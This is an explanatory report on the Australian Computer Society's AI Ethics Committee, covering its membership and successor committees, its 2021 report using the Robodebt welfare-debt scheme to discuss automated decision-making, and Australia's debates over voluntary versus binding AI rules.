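# The Australian Computer Society's AI Ethics Committee and its work on ethical AI

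## The committee: origins, members and successors

The Australian Computer Society (ACS) is Australia's professional association for people who work in computing. In October 2017 it announced an Artificial Intelligence Ethics Committee of ten volunteers, one of several new groups set up to advise the ACS and comment on new technology. The ACS later also called it the AI & Ethics Committee, and it still existed under that name in November 2025. The committee changed chairs at least twice in its first eight years. During 2026 the ACS published web pages for two new AI committees, and by November that year its list of committee leaders included nobody for AI ethics.

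### What the ACS is and what it can require

ACS (2017) reported more than 22,000 members in the press release that announced the committee. By June 2020 membership had grown to 48,025, according to ACS's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). A more recent profile, ISACA's *Australian Computer Society*, lists more than 41,600 members. These totals are a loose guide to active participation because they have included complimentary memberships. Total membership fell 14.7% in 2024–25, which ACS (2025) attributed largely to a drop in complimentary members after system changes.

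The society's stated purposes include winning recognition for technology workers and promoting good policy on information technology. It also accredits university computing degrees, certifies individual professionals and assesses the skills of technology workers who want to migrate to Australia. In 2019–20 membership fees brought in only A$3.2 million of its A$49.8 million income, while the category its accounts call "professional standards" brought in A$41.7 million. In 2025 the ACS named uncertainty over federal migration policy as the biggest risk to its income. The society therefore advises the government on technology while depending on government policy for a good part of its income. There is no sign that this affected the AI Ethics Committee's work.

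The ACS is legally an incorporated association in the Australian Capital Territory, as ACS (2025) explained in a notice to members. It isn't a regulator. It can set conditions for joining, it has a code of conduct, and it decides who may call themselves an ACS Certified Professional. Governments recognise that title under a professional standards scheme, which caps the holder's legal liability. Unlike medicine, however, computing is not a licensed occupation in Australia, so a programmer who leaves the ACS can go on programming. The society can only make recommendations to organisations that buy AI systems, such as banks and government departments.

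In this report, automated decision-making means using a computer system to make, or help make, a decision about a person, whether by fixed rules or by machine learning (software that derives its own rules from examples). A program that rejects every loan applicant below a set income is one example. Another is a model that has learned from past loans to score new applicants, even if a bank officer reads the score and makes the final decision. The definition is deliberately wider than AI because a simple formula can do as much damage as a sophisticated model if an organisation applies it to enough people. A 2021 ACS report on AI decision-making drew on such a case.

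### Formation in 2017

In June 2017 the ACS called for volunteers for nine specialist committees, on subjects from blockchain to computing education. Ninety-six people applied. The October press release doesn't list applicants by committee, so the number who wanted to work on AI ethics is unknown.

ACS vice-presidents and directors chose the members for their own areas, and an independent panellist took part to keep the selection consistent. The panels also considered diversity within each committee. Anthony Wong, then the society's president, congratulated the successful candidates on getting through a process the release calls "extensive". The process may not have been very selective, because the nine committees had 69 seats and two people held two each, so about seven in ten applicants got in if all the members had applied.

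The ACS later described a more specific procedure in its *Annual Report 2024 / 2025* (2025), written for the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP). A panel of three interviews each candidate for a committee or representative post that involves technical expertise. However, the passage is about choosing Australians for IFIP roles, so it may not describe how anyone joined the AI committee.

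The new committees reported to three advisory boards, which covered membership, the profession and technical matters. The AI Ethics Committee reported to the Technical Advisory Board, as did the committees for blockchain, cyber security, data sharing and the Internet of Things. The AI Ethics Committee's chair, the technology lawyer Peter Leonard, also sat on the board. His committee was the only one of the five technical committees without a vice-chair.

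The ACS had a separate general Ethics Committee under its Profession Advisory Board, which shared no members with the AI Ethics Committee. By 2020 the profession board was reviewing the ACS Code of Conduct and advising on ethics training for members. The technical board identified subjects on which the ACS should take a policy position and gave it expert advice. The AI Ethics Committee was therefore well placed to suggest what the ACS should tell a government about AI, while the profession board was mainly responsible for deciding how ACS members should behave when building AI systems.

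### Who sat on it

The other nine founders were Hussein Abbass, Rosalyn Bell, Shlomo Berkovsky, Richard Lucas, Maurice Pagnucco, Simeon Simoff, Chris Vien, Toby Walsh and Kimberlee Weatherall. The press release lists their titles but not their employers. Five of the ten founders were professors, including Weatherall, whose field is law, and Walsh, one of Australia's best-known AI researchers. Leonard had just retired as a partner at the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

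Five lists survive from the years that followed, if the founding one is included:

| Date of list | Led by | Members | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Peter Leonard | 10 | 10 |
| 2019–20 | Peter Leonard | 11 | 8 |
| Undated, 2021 or later | Aurelie Jacquet and Kimberlee Weatherall | 11 | 5 |
| November 2025 | Simeon Simoff, with Mark Pedersen as vice-chair | 15 | 4 |
| March 2026 | Mark Pedersen as vice-chair | 7 | 0 |

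Not much changed at first. Lucas and Vien had left by 2019–20, and Katie Payten, Kelvin Ross and Rob Nicolls had joined. The larger turnover came with the next list, in ACS's *Artificial intelligence Ethics Committee*. Leonard, Pagnucco, Simoff, Walsh and Weatherall were the founders still there, and Ross stayed too. Jacquet, a specialist in AI standards, shared the chair with Weatherall. The other newcomers were Angela Kim, James Wan, Khimji Vaghjiani and Andrew Bell, a data manager at the electricity company Essential Energy. (Andrew Bell is not the founder Rosalyn Bell, who had gone by then.)

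That list dates from March 2021 at the earliest, though the biographies on it vary widely in age. Jacquet's mentions her place on the New South Wales Government's AI Advisory Committee, which was new that month, according to a biography of Leonard from the Law Society of NSW (2021). Leonard's entry still lists him as chair of the ethics committee, and Pagnucco's lists him as head of the computing school at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), a post he left in September 2019.

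Leonard was apparently still chair at the time, because iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members* described him that way. This isn't conclusive, since journalists often take such descriptions from biographies that people supply. ACS's *Technical Advisory Board*, another undated page, also lists Jacquet and Weatherall as the two chairs, so their joint leadership was not an error on a single page. Their joint leadership had ended by November 2024, when an archived copy of the committee's page listed Simoff as chair. The ACS pages give no date for either handover.

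The list of fifteen comes from a November 2025 copy of ACS's *Artificial Intelligence & Ethics Committee Members*. It again includes an outdated biography, listing Jacquet as an ordinary member while the text under her name still calls her co-chair. Pedersen's position is more certain, because he signed *Australia’s AI moment* (Pedersen, 2025), an article for ACS members, as vice-chair of the AI & Ethics Committee on 7 November 2025.

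All eleven people on the co-chairs' list except Weatherall were still there. The five additions were Pedersen, Baker Tamory, Lynn Warneke, Ana Hol and Vi Nguyen.

By then the committee's balance had shifted from universities towards business. Under Jacquet and Weatherall it had four academics, two practising lawyers and five people from companies or consultancies. In November 2025 it again had four academics and two lawyers, but the business group had grown to eight. (Nguyen has no biography, so the count leaves her out.) The newcomers knew a good deal about how organisations buy and test AI. Pedersen was chief technology officer of KJR, a software-testing firm that Ross had founded and still chaired. Tamory led Microsoft's data and AI strategy work with the largest departments of the New South Wales Government.

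That experience is useful for an ethics committee but is also an obvious source of conflicts of interest. The issue wasn't new, since Leonard had advised AI businesses from the start. The committee's page lists no rule for handling such conflicts.

Over the following summer, Simoff, Pagnucco, Leonard and Walsh, who had linked the committee to its beginnings, all left within about four months. Their reasons for leaving are not on record. By March 2026 the committee's page listed only seven members, none of them a founder. Five of the seven later joined one of the new committees. Of those five, only Hol, an associate dean at Western Sydney University, worked mainly at a university.

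### The mission it stated

The ACS gave the committee an ambitious "primary mission", to "establish guidelines, principles, and frameworks that govern" how people develop, deploy and use AI in Australia. The page lists fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and bias as the ethical questions for the committee to examine. The committee was to pursue its mission through education, policy advocacy and research, with partners in universities, industry, government and civil society.

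The word "govern", taken literally, overstates the committee's role. As a volunteer committee inside a voluntary association, it could write guidelines, but nobody outside the ACS had to follow them, and it did not control the ACS's own code of conduct. The ACS's 2020 annual report gives a more realistic account, describing the society's advisory boards and committees as the usual source of its policy responses. On that account, the committee would have influence through whatever the ACS then chose to publish or submit.

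ACS's *Data Sharing Committee Members* introduces a sister committee in nearly the same way, including the opening about a world in which technology is everywhere and the list of sectors that ought to work together. The exact wording therefore looks like house style, and is probably weak evidence of what the members of either committee had agreed to do.

Evidence of the committee's work is patchier. In November 2019 Leonard and Weatherall taught a class called "Data Governance for Good AI", in a series that the Technical Advisory Board ran before a New South Wales summit on AI. The board's position papers for 2019–20 dealt with digital health records, encryption law, the security of smart-city devices and the government's COVID-19 tracing app. The annual report doesn't credit any of them to the AI Ethics Committee. Some committee members may well have contributed, since the board also did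 technical reviews of every ACS report that year, but the ACS did not record who worked on each one.

### Two new committees in 2026

By June 2026 the ACS had a page for an AI in Society Committee, and by November it also had one for an AI Technology Advancement Committee. Together they cover more than the old committee did. The first looks at how AI affects people and the second at getting more and better AI built, a division that the 2017 structure did not have.

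AI in Society is the closer of the two to the original committee. ACS's *AI in Society Committee Members* gives its mission as promoting "awareness, understanding, and thoughtful engagement with AI". The committee still covers ethics, bias, accountability and privacy, and adds the future of work and digital inclusion. Its role is to support the creation of frameworks, whereas the old committee was supposed to establish them. The more modest wording better describes what a committee like this can do.

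The new committee had thirteen members in June 2026. Five of them, Tamory, Pedersen, Kim, Warneke and Hol, were on the old committee's March list. The eight newcomers included Theresa Anderson, a data ethicist, and Anthony Wong, who had announced the original committee nine years earlier as ACS president and has since also led IFIP. By November, Kim was chair and Anderson vice-chair, according to ACS's *AI in Society Committee*. ACS's *Professional Ethics Committee* also lists Anderson, so the society's AI and professional ethics committees now share a member, which they did not in 2017.

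The AI Technology Advancement Committee exists instead to speed up the development and adoption of AI in Australia, according to ACS's *AI Technology Advancement Committee*. Its tasks are to identify emerging technologies, promote reference architectures (standard designs that other builders can copy), contribute to technical standards and point out investment opportunities. The statement of aims calls for "responsible advancement" but doesn't use the word "ethics". Several members do work on ethics, including the vice-chair, Ruth Marshall, who has spent the past decade on frameworks for the ethical use of data in AI.

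Only one of its nine members, Andrew Bell, had served on the AI Ethics Committee. The committee's own page lists Benjamin DiMarco, a specialist in cyber risk and insurance, as chair, but ACS's *Technical Advisory Board Members* lists him as vice-chair. Jacquet, the former co-chair, is on neither new committee.

There appears to be no ACS announcement explaining the change. The society wouldn't have needed one, since its advisory boards could create and dissolve committees, at least under the 2020 arrangements. In late November 2026 the Technical Advisory Board's page listed leaders for both new AI committees but none for AI ethics, so the new committees probably replaced the old one. But according to the same page, the board had nine committees, and leaders were named for only eight, so it's unclear whether the AI Ethics Committee has formally ended.

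## The 2021 report on AI decision-making and the Robodebt case

In June 2021 the ACS published *The Ethics and Risks of AI Decision-Making*, with a foreword by Peter Leonard as chair of the AI Ethics Committee. His main example was Robodebt, the Australian government's unlawful automated scheme for claiming debts from welfare recipients. The Federal Court had approved a settlement with the scheme's victims earlier that month. This account relies on an article in Information Age, the ACS's own magazine, which doesn't say who wrote the report. Leonard's foreword is therefore the only clear link between the report and the committee. The ACS white papers on data sharing came from a different group, led by Ian Oppermann.

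### What the report argued

The report noted that Australia had no regulation to ensure that AI was fair, equitable, accountable and transparent. It said formal regulation "may be a necessary and proportionate measure" where automation exposes people to a high enough risk of harm. Regulation may also be justified where the uncertainty is unacceptably high because nobody can properly assess the risk or tell whether precautions will work. The report also suggested interim rules for particular industries or uses where the possible harm is large enough to justify acting before the evidence is complete. Information Age doesn't name the industries.

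The report also warned that technology was moving faster than the skills of many senior executives, and that risk-management specialists were among those still catching up. This gap is serious because a bank or government department would normally expect those specialists to notice a dangerous system.

Data scientists and IT professionals, by contrast, were "straddling both sides of the divide" because they design, test and introduce these systems. According to the report, they should understand their responsibilities, have suitable tools and methods, and be able to guide their organisations through the change. These are demanding expectations for staff who usually lack the authority to overrule anyone.

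### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records from employers show earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, had compared the two sets of records for years. Staff treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. This history comes from the overview by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into Robodebt, as reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

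Robodebt removed most of the human checking. After pilots in 2015 and a limited release, the department fully launched the online version in September 2016. It worked roughly like this:

1. The system compared the income an employer had reported with the income the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period.
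4. If the average for a fortnight was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system inferred an overpayment and the department claimed the money back. It could add a 10% penalty.

In an invented example, someone earns $2,600 in each of 10 fortnights. In the other 16, they earn nothing, draw benefits and correctly declare no income. Their employer reports $26,000 for the year. The system divides that by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight, so it wrongly counts $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 16 fortnights on benefits, or $16,000 altogether.

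Averaging also understates this person's pay by $1,600 in each of the 10 working fortnights, which comes to the same $16,000. But they drew no benefits in those fortnights, so the second error does nothing to cancel the first. (The debt itself would be smaller than $16,000, because it is the benefit the person would have lost by earning that much.)

The method would have given the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in the example if the 10 fortnights had been consecutive and the employer had reported the exact dates. But employers didn't have to report any period more precise than the financial year.

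Averaging was common rather than a last resort. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department, partly because many letters went to old addresses. Others logged on and confirmed that the yearly total was correct without being warned that this could produce a debt. By late January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

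### How many people and how much money

Published totals for the scheme differ, mostly because they measure different things. The department sent letters to more than a million current and former recipients, according to a case study by Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), in *Robodebt*. Of these people, 526,000 received debt notices, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* gives the court's narrower count of 433,000 people against whom the government unlawfully raised debts. The figure of 526,000 probably includes some people whose debts rested on other evidence.

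The court put the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, of which the government had recovered A$751 million from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission gave slightly different figures, with A$746 million refunded to about 381,000 people and A$1.751 billion in debts written off. The A$1.751 billion probably includes the refunded money, since it nearly matches the court's total for all the unlawful debts.

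Sources differ on the value of the 2021 class action settlement. The University of Queensland article puts it at A$1.8 billion or more, while ANU's *Robo don't misuse algorithmic decision making systems* gives A$1.2 billion. Neither figure should be read as compensation paid on top of refunds. The larger figure is close to the total of unlawful debts, so most of it was probably refunds and cancelled claims.

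The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Clarke and colleagues estimate that the scheme had a net cost of about A$3 billion. Debts raised under the scheme contributed to the suicides of two young men, and the Royal Commission was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

### Leonard's diagnosis and remedy

In his foreword, Leonard argued that a calculation can be correct when people apply it properly, yet unfair and illegal when they apply it more widely without checking for errors. He developed the point in UNSW BusinessThink's *How to avoid the ethical pitfalls of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a version of which UNSW (2021) published in June. He gave his own views there as a professor at the university's business school, though the article also identified him as the ACS committee's chair.

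"The algorithm was only part of the problem," he said. The larger fault lay with officials who hadn't learned its limits and relied too heavily on its output. They failed to consider all the relevant facts about a person, as the law required, because they applied one formula to everybody.

Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) put more weight on the calculation. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, they placed the fault in the algorithm, though they also wanted a stronger culture of ethics and accountability in institutions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as part of the algorithm. Dividing 26,000 by 26 is sound arithmetic, and the mistake was to treat the answer as evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight.

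Leonard is less convincing on who was likely to suffer from that mistake. He described automated systems that work "in the middle of the Bell curve" but fail for vulnerable people and minorities. But Robodebt failed in typical cases because, as Clarke and colleagues note, most welfare recipients' earnings vary a lot over the year. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford made a similar point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students were especially badly placed, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had spotted the problem in 2017 and at first couldn't believe it.

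Leonard proposed checking the whole decision chain, the sequence of data, software and people through which an organisation reaches a decision. He argued that organisations often assess the risks of each part separately and miss what happens when the parts work together. They may also be unsure whether the data scientists, the technology staff or the business managers should handle a given risk. Robodebt fits this description well. The tax records were adequate for collecting tax, and comparing them with Centrelink's had been a reasonable way to choose files for review, but both became dangerous when the department removed the review.

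He called the work of putting this into practice "translational". Somebody has to turn a value such as fairness into a procedure that an organisation can follow, which means getting academics, regulators and businesses to understand one another. His model was the privacy impact assessment. A right to privacy is vague, but in an assessment trained staff can examine how a project collects and handles personal information, work out who it might harm, and recommend specific changes.

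Leonard didn't describe the equivalent for Robodebt, but an assessor could have tested the scheme without advanced mathematics by running the averaging on a few hundred old files with complete payslips and counting the false debts. They could also have asked what would happen to people who never received the letter, and who had the authority to stop the scheme if the error rate was high.

He didn't think procedures would be enough without enforcement. He argued that organisations should first learn how to get good results, and that regulators should then come behind "with a big stick" for those that don't use the tools properly. The tools would also have to be simple, because he considered small, fast-growing companies with few internal checks "the really dangerous ones".

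### Whether Robodebt is a lesson about AI

Robodebt is an awkward example for a report on AI because the system applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, objected that AI was getting the blame for "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale" (Bushell-Embling, *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, 2023).

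He was right about the technology. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described an "extremely rigid" system of business rules. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also said in a later briefing that Robodebt was not an example of AI. Some scholars define AI more broadly, and *The Automated Welfare State*, an academic book chapter, treats automated decision-making as a subset of it, but a wider definition doesn't answer the objection.

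Leonard's argument still holds, because he was concerned with what people do with a machine's output, and an official can trust a formula too much just as easily as a trained model. He and van den Hengel agree on the main point, that the humans were to blame.

Van den Hengel went further and said that with AI "we'd never have had Robodebt". That seems much too optimistic. A machine-learning model given the same yearly totals would still have had to estimate which fortnights a person worked. Its estimates might have been better, but a department determined to treat estimates as proof could still have sent out debt notices.

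The case for checking complex models is stronger because their errors can be very hard to trace, while anyone can find the error in Robodebt's averaging by hand. The Royal Commission warned that more sophisticated systems could do even more damage for this reason, and because of the speed and scale at which governments can use them.

### What officials knew

Leonard gave his account two years before the Royal Commission reported in July 2023. He thought the officials had failed to learn the system's limits. The Commission found that some of them knew about the central problem before the scheme began, so his account looks generous to them.

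In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 acknowledged the department's advice that the law would have to change. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It avoided the legal problem by not mentioning averaging, and Cabinet approved it.

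Several later chances to stop the scheme came to nothing, according to the overview in the Tasmanian Times:

- In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about its legality. Senior officials gave him the 2014 advice with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. He reported that the system raised accurate debts on the available information, and ministers cited his report for years.
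- Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The Department of Human Services dealt with those cases and carried on.
- In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice said that the method was not permissible. Nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

The government backed down only in November 2019, after its senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had reached the same conclusion and the government faced challenges in the Federal Court.

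In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) added findings about six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It made the same finding against Serena Wilson for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court's. It didn't refer either official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

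This is a problem for a remedy built on better internal assurance, which helps an organisation that wants to find its mistakes but does much less against people who hide them. Good advice was also already available. *Computer says no* (2017), an article in a legal journal, describes a report on automated government decisions that the Administrative Review Council published in 2004. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, Robodebt clearly breached best-practice guidelines on such systems, as well as privacy and secrecy laws. A joint submission by AUSCL, Allens Hub and Gradient (2023), three groups concerned with technology and law, argued that the government could have avoided the harm by applying the submission's criteria for trustworthy systems. That is probably true, but the difficulty was getting the government to apply any criteria.

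The same facts complicate the ACS report's case for regulation. Robodebt would easily have qualified as high-risk, but it was already illegal, and another rule might have been broken too. It would have helped most to have someone outside the two departments with the power to see the method and the legal advice.

Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) go in this direction. The Commission wanted legal advice to accompany budget proposals, and wanted agencies to release their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted these recommendations at least in principle, though agreeing to consider the framework and audit body did not commit it to creating either. In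 January 2025 the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting on both, as AIIA's *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025) shows.

### The responsibility of IT staff

The ACS had commented on Robodebt well before the 2021 report, and before its AI Ethics Committee existed. In *A case for professional standards*, a column from about early 2017, ACS president Anthony Wong argued that IT professionals owed the public a duty of care and should make sure that automated systems had proper checks. He also suggested guidelines to keep some human oversight of government algorithms. Wong's tone was mild. He repeated an academic's warning that the system was using data for a purpose it didn't suit, but he credited the government with softening the scheme and didn't call for its suspension.

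Craig McDonald, a Fellow of the ACS and emeritus professor of informatics at the University of Canberra, was much blunter in 2020. In *IT professionals are to blame for robodebt*, written in his own name for the society's magazine, he held "a small cluster of ICT people" responsible for the distress of hundreds of thousands. The ACS code puts the public interest first, followed by quality of life, and also requires competence. He thought the people who built Robodebt had failed on all three, and asked what competent data scientist or software engineer could have built a system that averaged income in this way.

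He anticipated the usual excuses, such as having only a minor role or just following instructions. He proposed that organisations conduct internal ethical impact evaluations and that professionals take personal responsibility. He also pointed readers to the ACS's confidential ethics advice service.

Information Age later called the article controversial, but neither the ACS, its committee nor anyone who worked on the system appears to have published a reply. Other writers divide the responsibility differently. Wigan (2020) held that government or management remains responsible for deploying a system, but that IT professionals are unusually well placed to foresee the results and should speak up when they are worried. Clarke and colleagues put more of the responsibility on a project's sponsors, who they said need to involve their technical staff, and called for effective whistleblower protection.

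McDonald's title goes too far. Officials chose income averaging, and the Royal Commission's overview puts most of the blame on ministers, senior officials and lawyers. The ACS code he appeals to also applies only to members, and nobody has published how many of Robodebt's builders belonged to the society.

His charge of incompetence has some support, though other failures are better evidence for it than the averaging he complained about. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match different versions of an employer's name. The department launched the system nationally without testing the screens on users, and planned to do that testing the following year. These are ordinary failures of software development, and a competent IT professional should have objected to them. The overview doesn't record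 whether any technical staff did.

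## The ACS and its committee members in national debates on AI rules

The ACS published its case for regulating risky automation in its 2021 report, when the federal government was relying on voluntary principles for AI. The government moved towards binding rules in 2024 but away from them in late 2025. The ACS took part in these debates mainly through its chief executives. Toby Walsh and Kimberlee Weatherall, two founders of the AI Ethics Committee, also took part, but on behalf of universities and research bodies or as individuals.

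### The voluntary principles of 2019

In April 2019 the government began consulting on *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), a discussion paper from Data61, the data-science arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. The paper proposed eight principles. The first three were that an AI system must produce more benefit than cost, that developers must not design it to harm or deceive people, and that it must obey the law. The rest covered privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability and contestability, which is people's ability to challenge an algorithm's decisions about them. The paper also offered a toolkit, starting with impact assessments, the kind of tool that Peter Leonard recommended after Robodebt.

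Dawson and colleagues thanked Walsh for reviewing the paper and gave his affiliations as Data61 and the University of New South Wales. That year Walsh also co-chaired a report, *The Effective and Ethical Development of Artificial Intelligence*, for the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), through which the country's learned academies advise on policy. Both roles were separate from his place on the ACS committee. ACOLA also responded to the Data61 paper, submitting its *Data61 Discussion Paper Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 31 May, the last day for comments.

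Weatherall, Young and colleagues (2019) also responded, in *Submission in response to the Data61 Discussion Paper*. The University of Sydney's library lists it under four personal names and does not mention the ACS. One of the four, Theresa Dirndorfer Anderson, is almost certainly the data ethicist who joined the ACS's AI in Society Committee in 2026. There is no sign of a submission from the ACS itself, but respondents could ask the department to keep theirs confidential.

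Critics of the paper included Access Now, an international digital rights group. It praised the paper's stance on accountability but called for a framework based on human rights. It also objected to the net-benefits principle and argued that unintended harm is still harm. The objection to net benefits is a good one, because a system that saves money for millions of taxpayers while falsely accusing a few thousand people could pass a net-benefits test, even though rights exist partly to prevent such trade-offs.

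Roger Clarke, a consultant and visiting professor at two universities, complained that Data61's analysis of threats was inadequate and its principles too narrow. He also accused it of a "failure to face up to the need for regulatory measures". That accusation is a little harsh, since Dawson and colleagues did list regulation among the ways to make opaque systems more transparent. But none of the consultation's seven questions was about whether Australia needed a new law.

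The government published its final AI Ethics Principles on 7 November 2019. There are again eight in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019):

- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI should do some good for people, society and the environment.
- Human-centred values: it should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
- Fairness: it should be open to everyone and shouldn't discriminate unfairly.
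- Privacy protection and security: it should uphold privacy and keep data secure.
- Reliability and safety: it should work dependably for the purpose its makers intended.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when they are dealing with AI and when it significantly affects them.
- Contestability: there should be a timely way to challenge a system that significantly affects a person, a community or the environment.
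- Accountability: the people responsible for each stage of a system should be identifiable and answer for the results, and humans should be able to oversee it.

Five of these carried over from the draft, some with changes. The final version explicitly included human rights, as Access Now had wanted, and dropped the net-benefits test. The critics gained nothing on enforcement, and the language became softer. Seven of the eight draft principles used "must", whereas the final list uses "should" throughout. Under the draft, people could challenge any algorithm that affected them, but the final version covers only significant effects. None of these changes made a legal difference, because the principles were voluntary.

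The consultation had drawn 130 written responses, which largely supported an approach based on principles, according to CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial*. Two banks, CBA and NAB, and the telecommunications company Telstra agreed to try the principles.

The department's page now describes the principles in the past tense. In August 2024 the department issued ten voluntary "guardrails" for AI safety, and in October 2025 it condensed them into six "essential practices", also voluntary, in its Guidance for AI Adoption. The department says the guidance "evolves" both the guardrails and the 2019 principles, and for practical purposes it has replaced them.

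### Towards binding rules, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the government consulted again, this time on AI regulation. Its Safe and Responsible AI discussion paper raised the risks of deepfakes and misinformation and asked how closely Australia should match the rules of its major trading partners, iTnews reported in *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*.

One of the responses came from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, which brings together nine universities. The submission, ADM+S (2023), is dated 4 August. Researchers from across the centre contributed, and ADM+S credits Weatherall, as a law professor at the University of Sydney, with leading and consolidating the work. She co-chaired the ACS committee at some point between 2021 and 2024 and may have held that post at the time, but the submission was the centre's, not the ACS's.

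The ACS made its own submission. In an ACS media release the following January, *Federal government makes important step in embracing AI* (2024), interim chief executive Josh Griggs said the submission had stressed that regulation should be "consistent and co-ordinated" so that Australia could build its capability safely and responsibly.

The government's interim response to the consultation, on 17 January 2024, prompted that release. The government was considering mandatory guardrails for developing and using AI in high-risk settings. It might amend existing laws or pass new ones to introduce them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*. It also planned a voluntary safety standard and a temporary group of expert advisers.

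Griggs welcomed this as a risk-based approach, which puts heavier duties on uses of AI that can do more harm. He wanted regulation that would secure AI's benefits while reducing "the real risks" of misuse, and hoped the advisers would take a holistic view, but he said little about what the rules should contain. Much of the release was about employment, including an ACS forecast that AI would change the roles of 75% of Australian workers. It repeated earlier ACS recommendations for training, help with career changes and frameworks to guide companies in adopting AI.

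In September 2024 the government released a detailed proposal for mandatory guardrails, which would have required organisations to plan for risks, test their models and be open about matters such as the data they used. These closely followed the voluntary guardrails, but the tenth was stricter. It would have required a conformity assessment to demonstrate and certify compliance with the guardrails, instead of consultation with the people a system affected.

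The proposal was in line with the 2021 ACS report. It also gained support in parliament in November 2024, when a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy. In its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024), the committee also called for the list of high-risk uses to include general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

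### The dispute over a pause

On 5 August 2025 the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails. The government was then preparing to regulate AI, possibly through a dedicated AI Act, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. In its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the commission asked the government to review existing laws for gaps first. If the government found any, it should try to fill them by amending those laws or passing technology-neutral ones, which apply to a harm regardless of the tool used to cause it. The commission said rules specifically for AI should be "a last resort".

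The commissioners explained their reasons more fully in December, in the final version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). They argued that most of AI's risks already existed, and that AI makes the harm easier to cause or more common. If an employer discriminates against job applicants, the harm is the same with or without AI, and a law that covers only discrimination involving AI leaves a loophole. Their example of good practice was a 2024 law on deepfakes, which makes it a crime to share sexual images without consent, whether the images are real or fake.

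The commissioners also thought the guardrails were badly designed. The proposal didn't account for what existing law could do, and it would have treated every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could include ordinary tools such as ChatGPT. It also regulated procedures, such as testing and keeping plans, which don't directly prevent harm. Medical devices already face similar requirements, so a second set would add costs without making patients safer. But the commissioners thought the same guardrails worked well as voluntary guidance, especially for small companies without their own risk procedures.

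Their evidence on costs is weaker. It comes largely from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. One study they cite found that investment in technology start-ups in Europe fell by 24% relative to the United States after the law took effect, and another found that the number of new apps entering the market halved. The commissioners acknowledged that most of this evidence is short-term. It also concerns a law that covers personal data throughout the economy, while the guardrails were for AI in high-risk settings.

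The A$116 billion that the commissioners expect AI to add to the economy over a decade is even less useful for judging the guardrails, because it is an estimate of what AI is worth rather than what the guardrails would cost. The commissioners estimated that organisations would use AI for 14% of economic activity and that it would raise productivity there by 16.4%. Multiplying the two gives a 2.3% gain in multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. They converted this into a 4.3% rise in labour productivity, the basis for the A$116 billion. They said they hadn't been able to estimate the effect of AI reforms directly.

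In its reply on 8 August, ACS (2025) supported many of the interim findings, including the preference for technology-neutral regulation, and agreed that existing law has gaps, but objected to the pause. Griggs, by now the permanent chief executive, said delay "risks undermining public confidence and leaving industry in limbo". The ACS wanted clear, risk-based rules that would change with the technology, give businesses certainty and protect the public. It proposed "parallel progress", in which the government would close gaps in the law while building skills and trust. The release doesn't mention the AI Ethics Committee.

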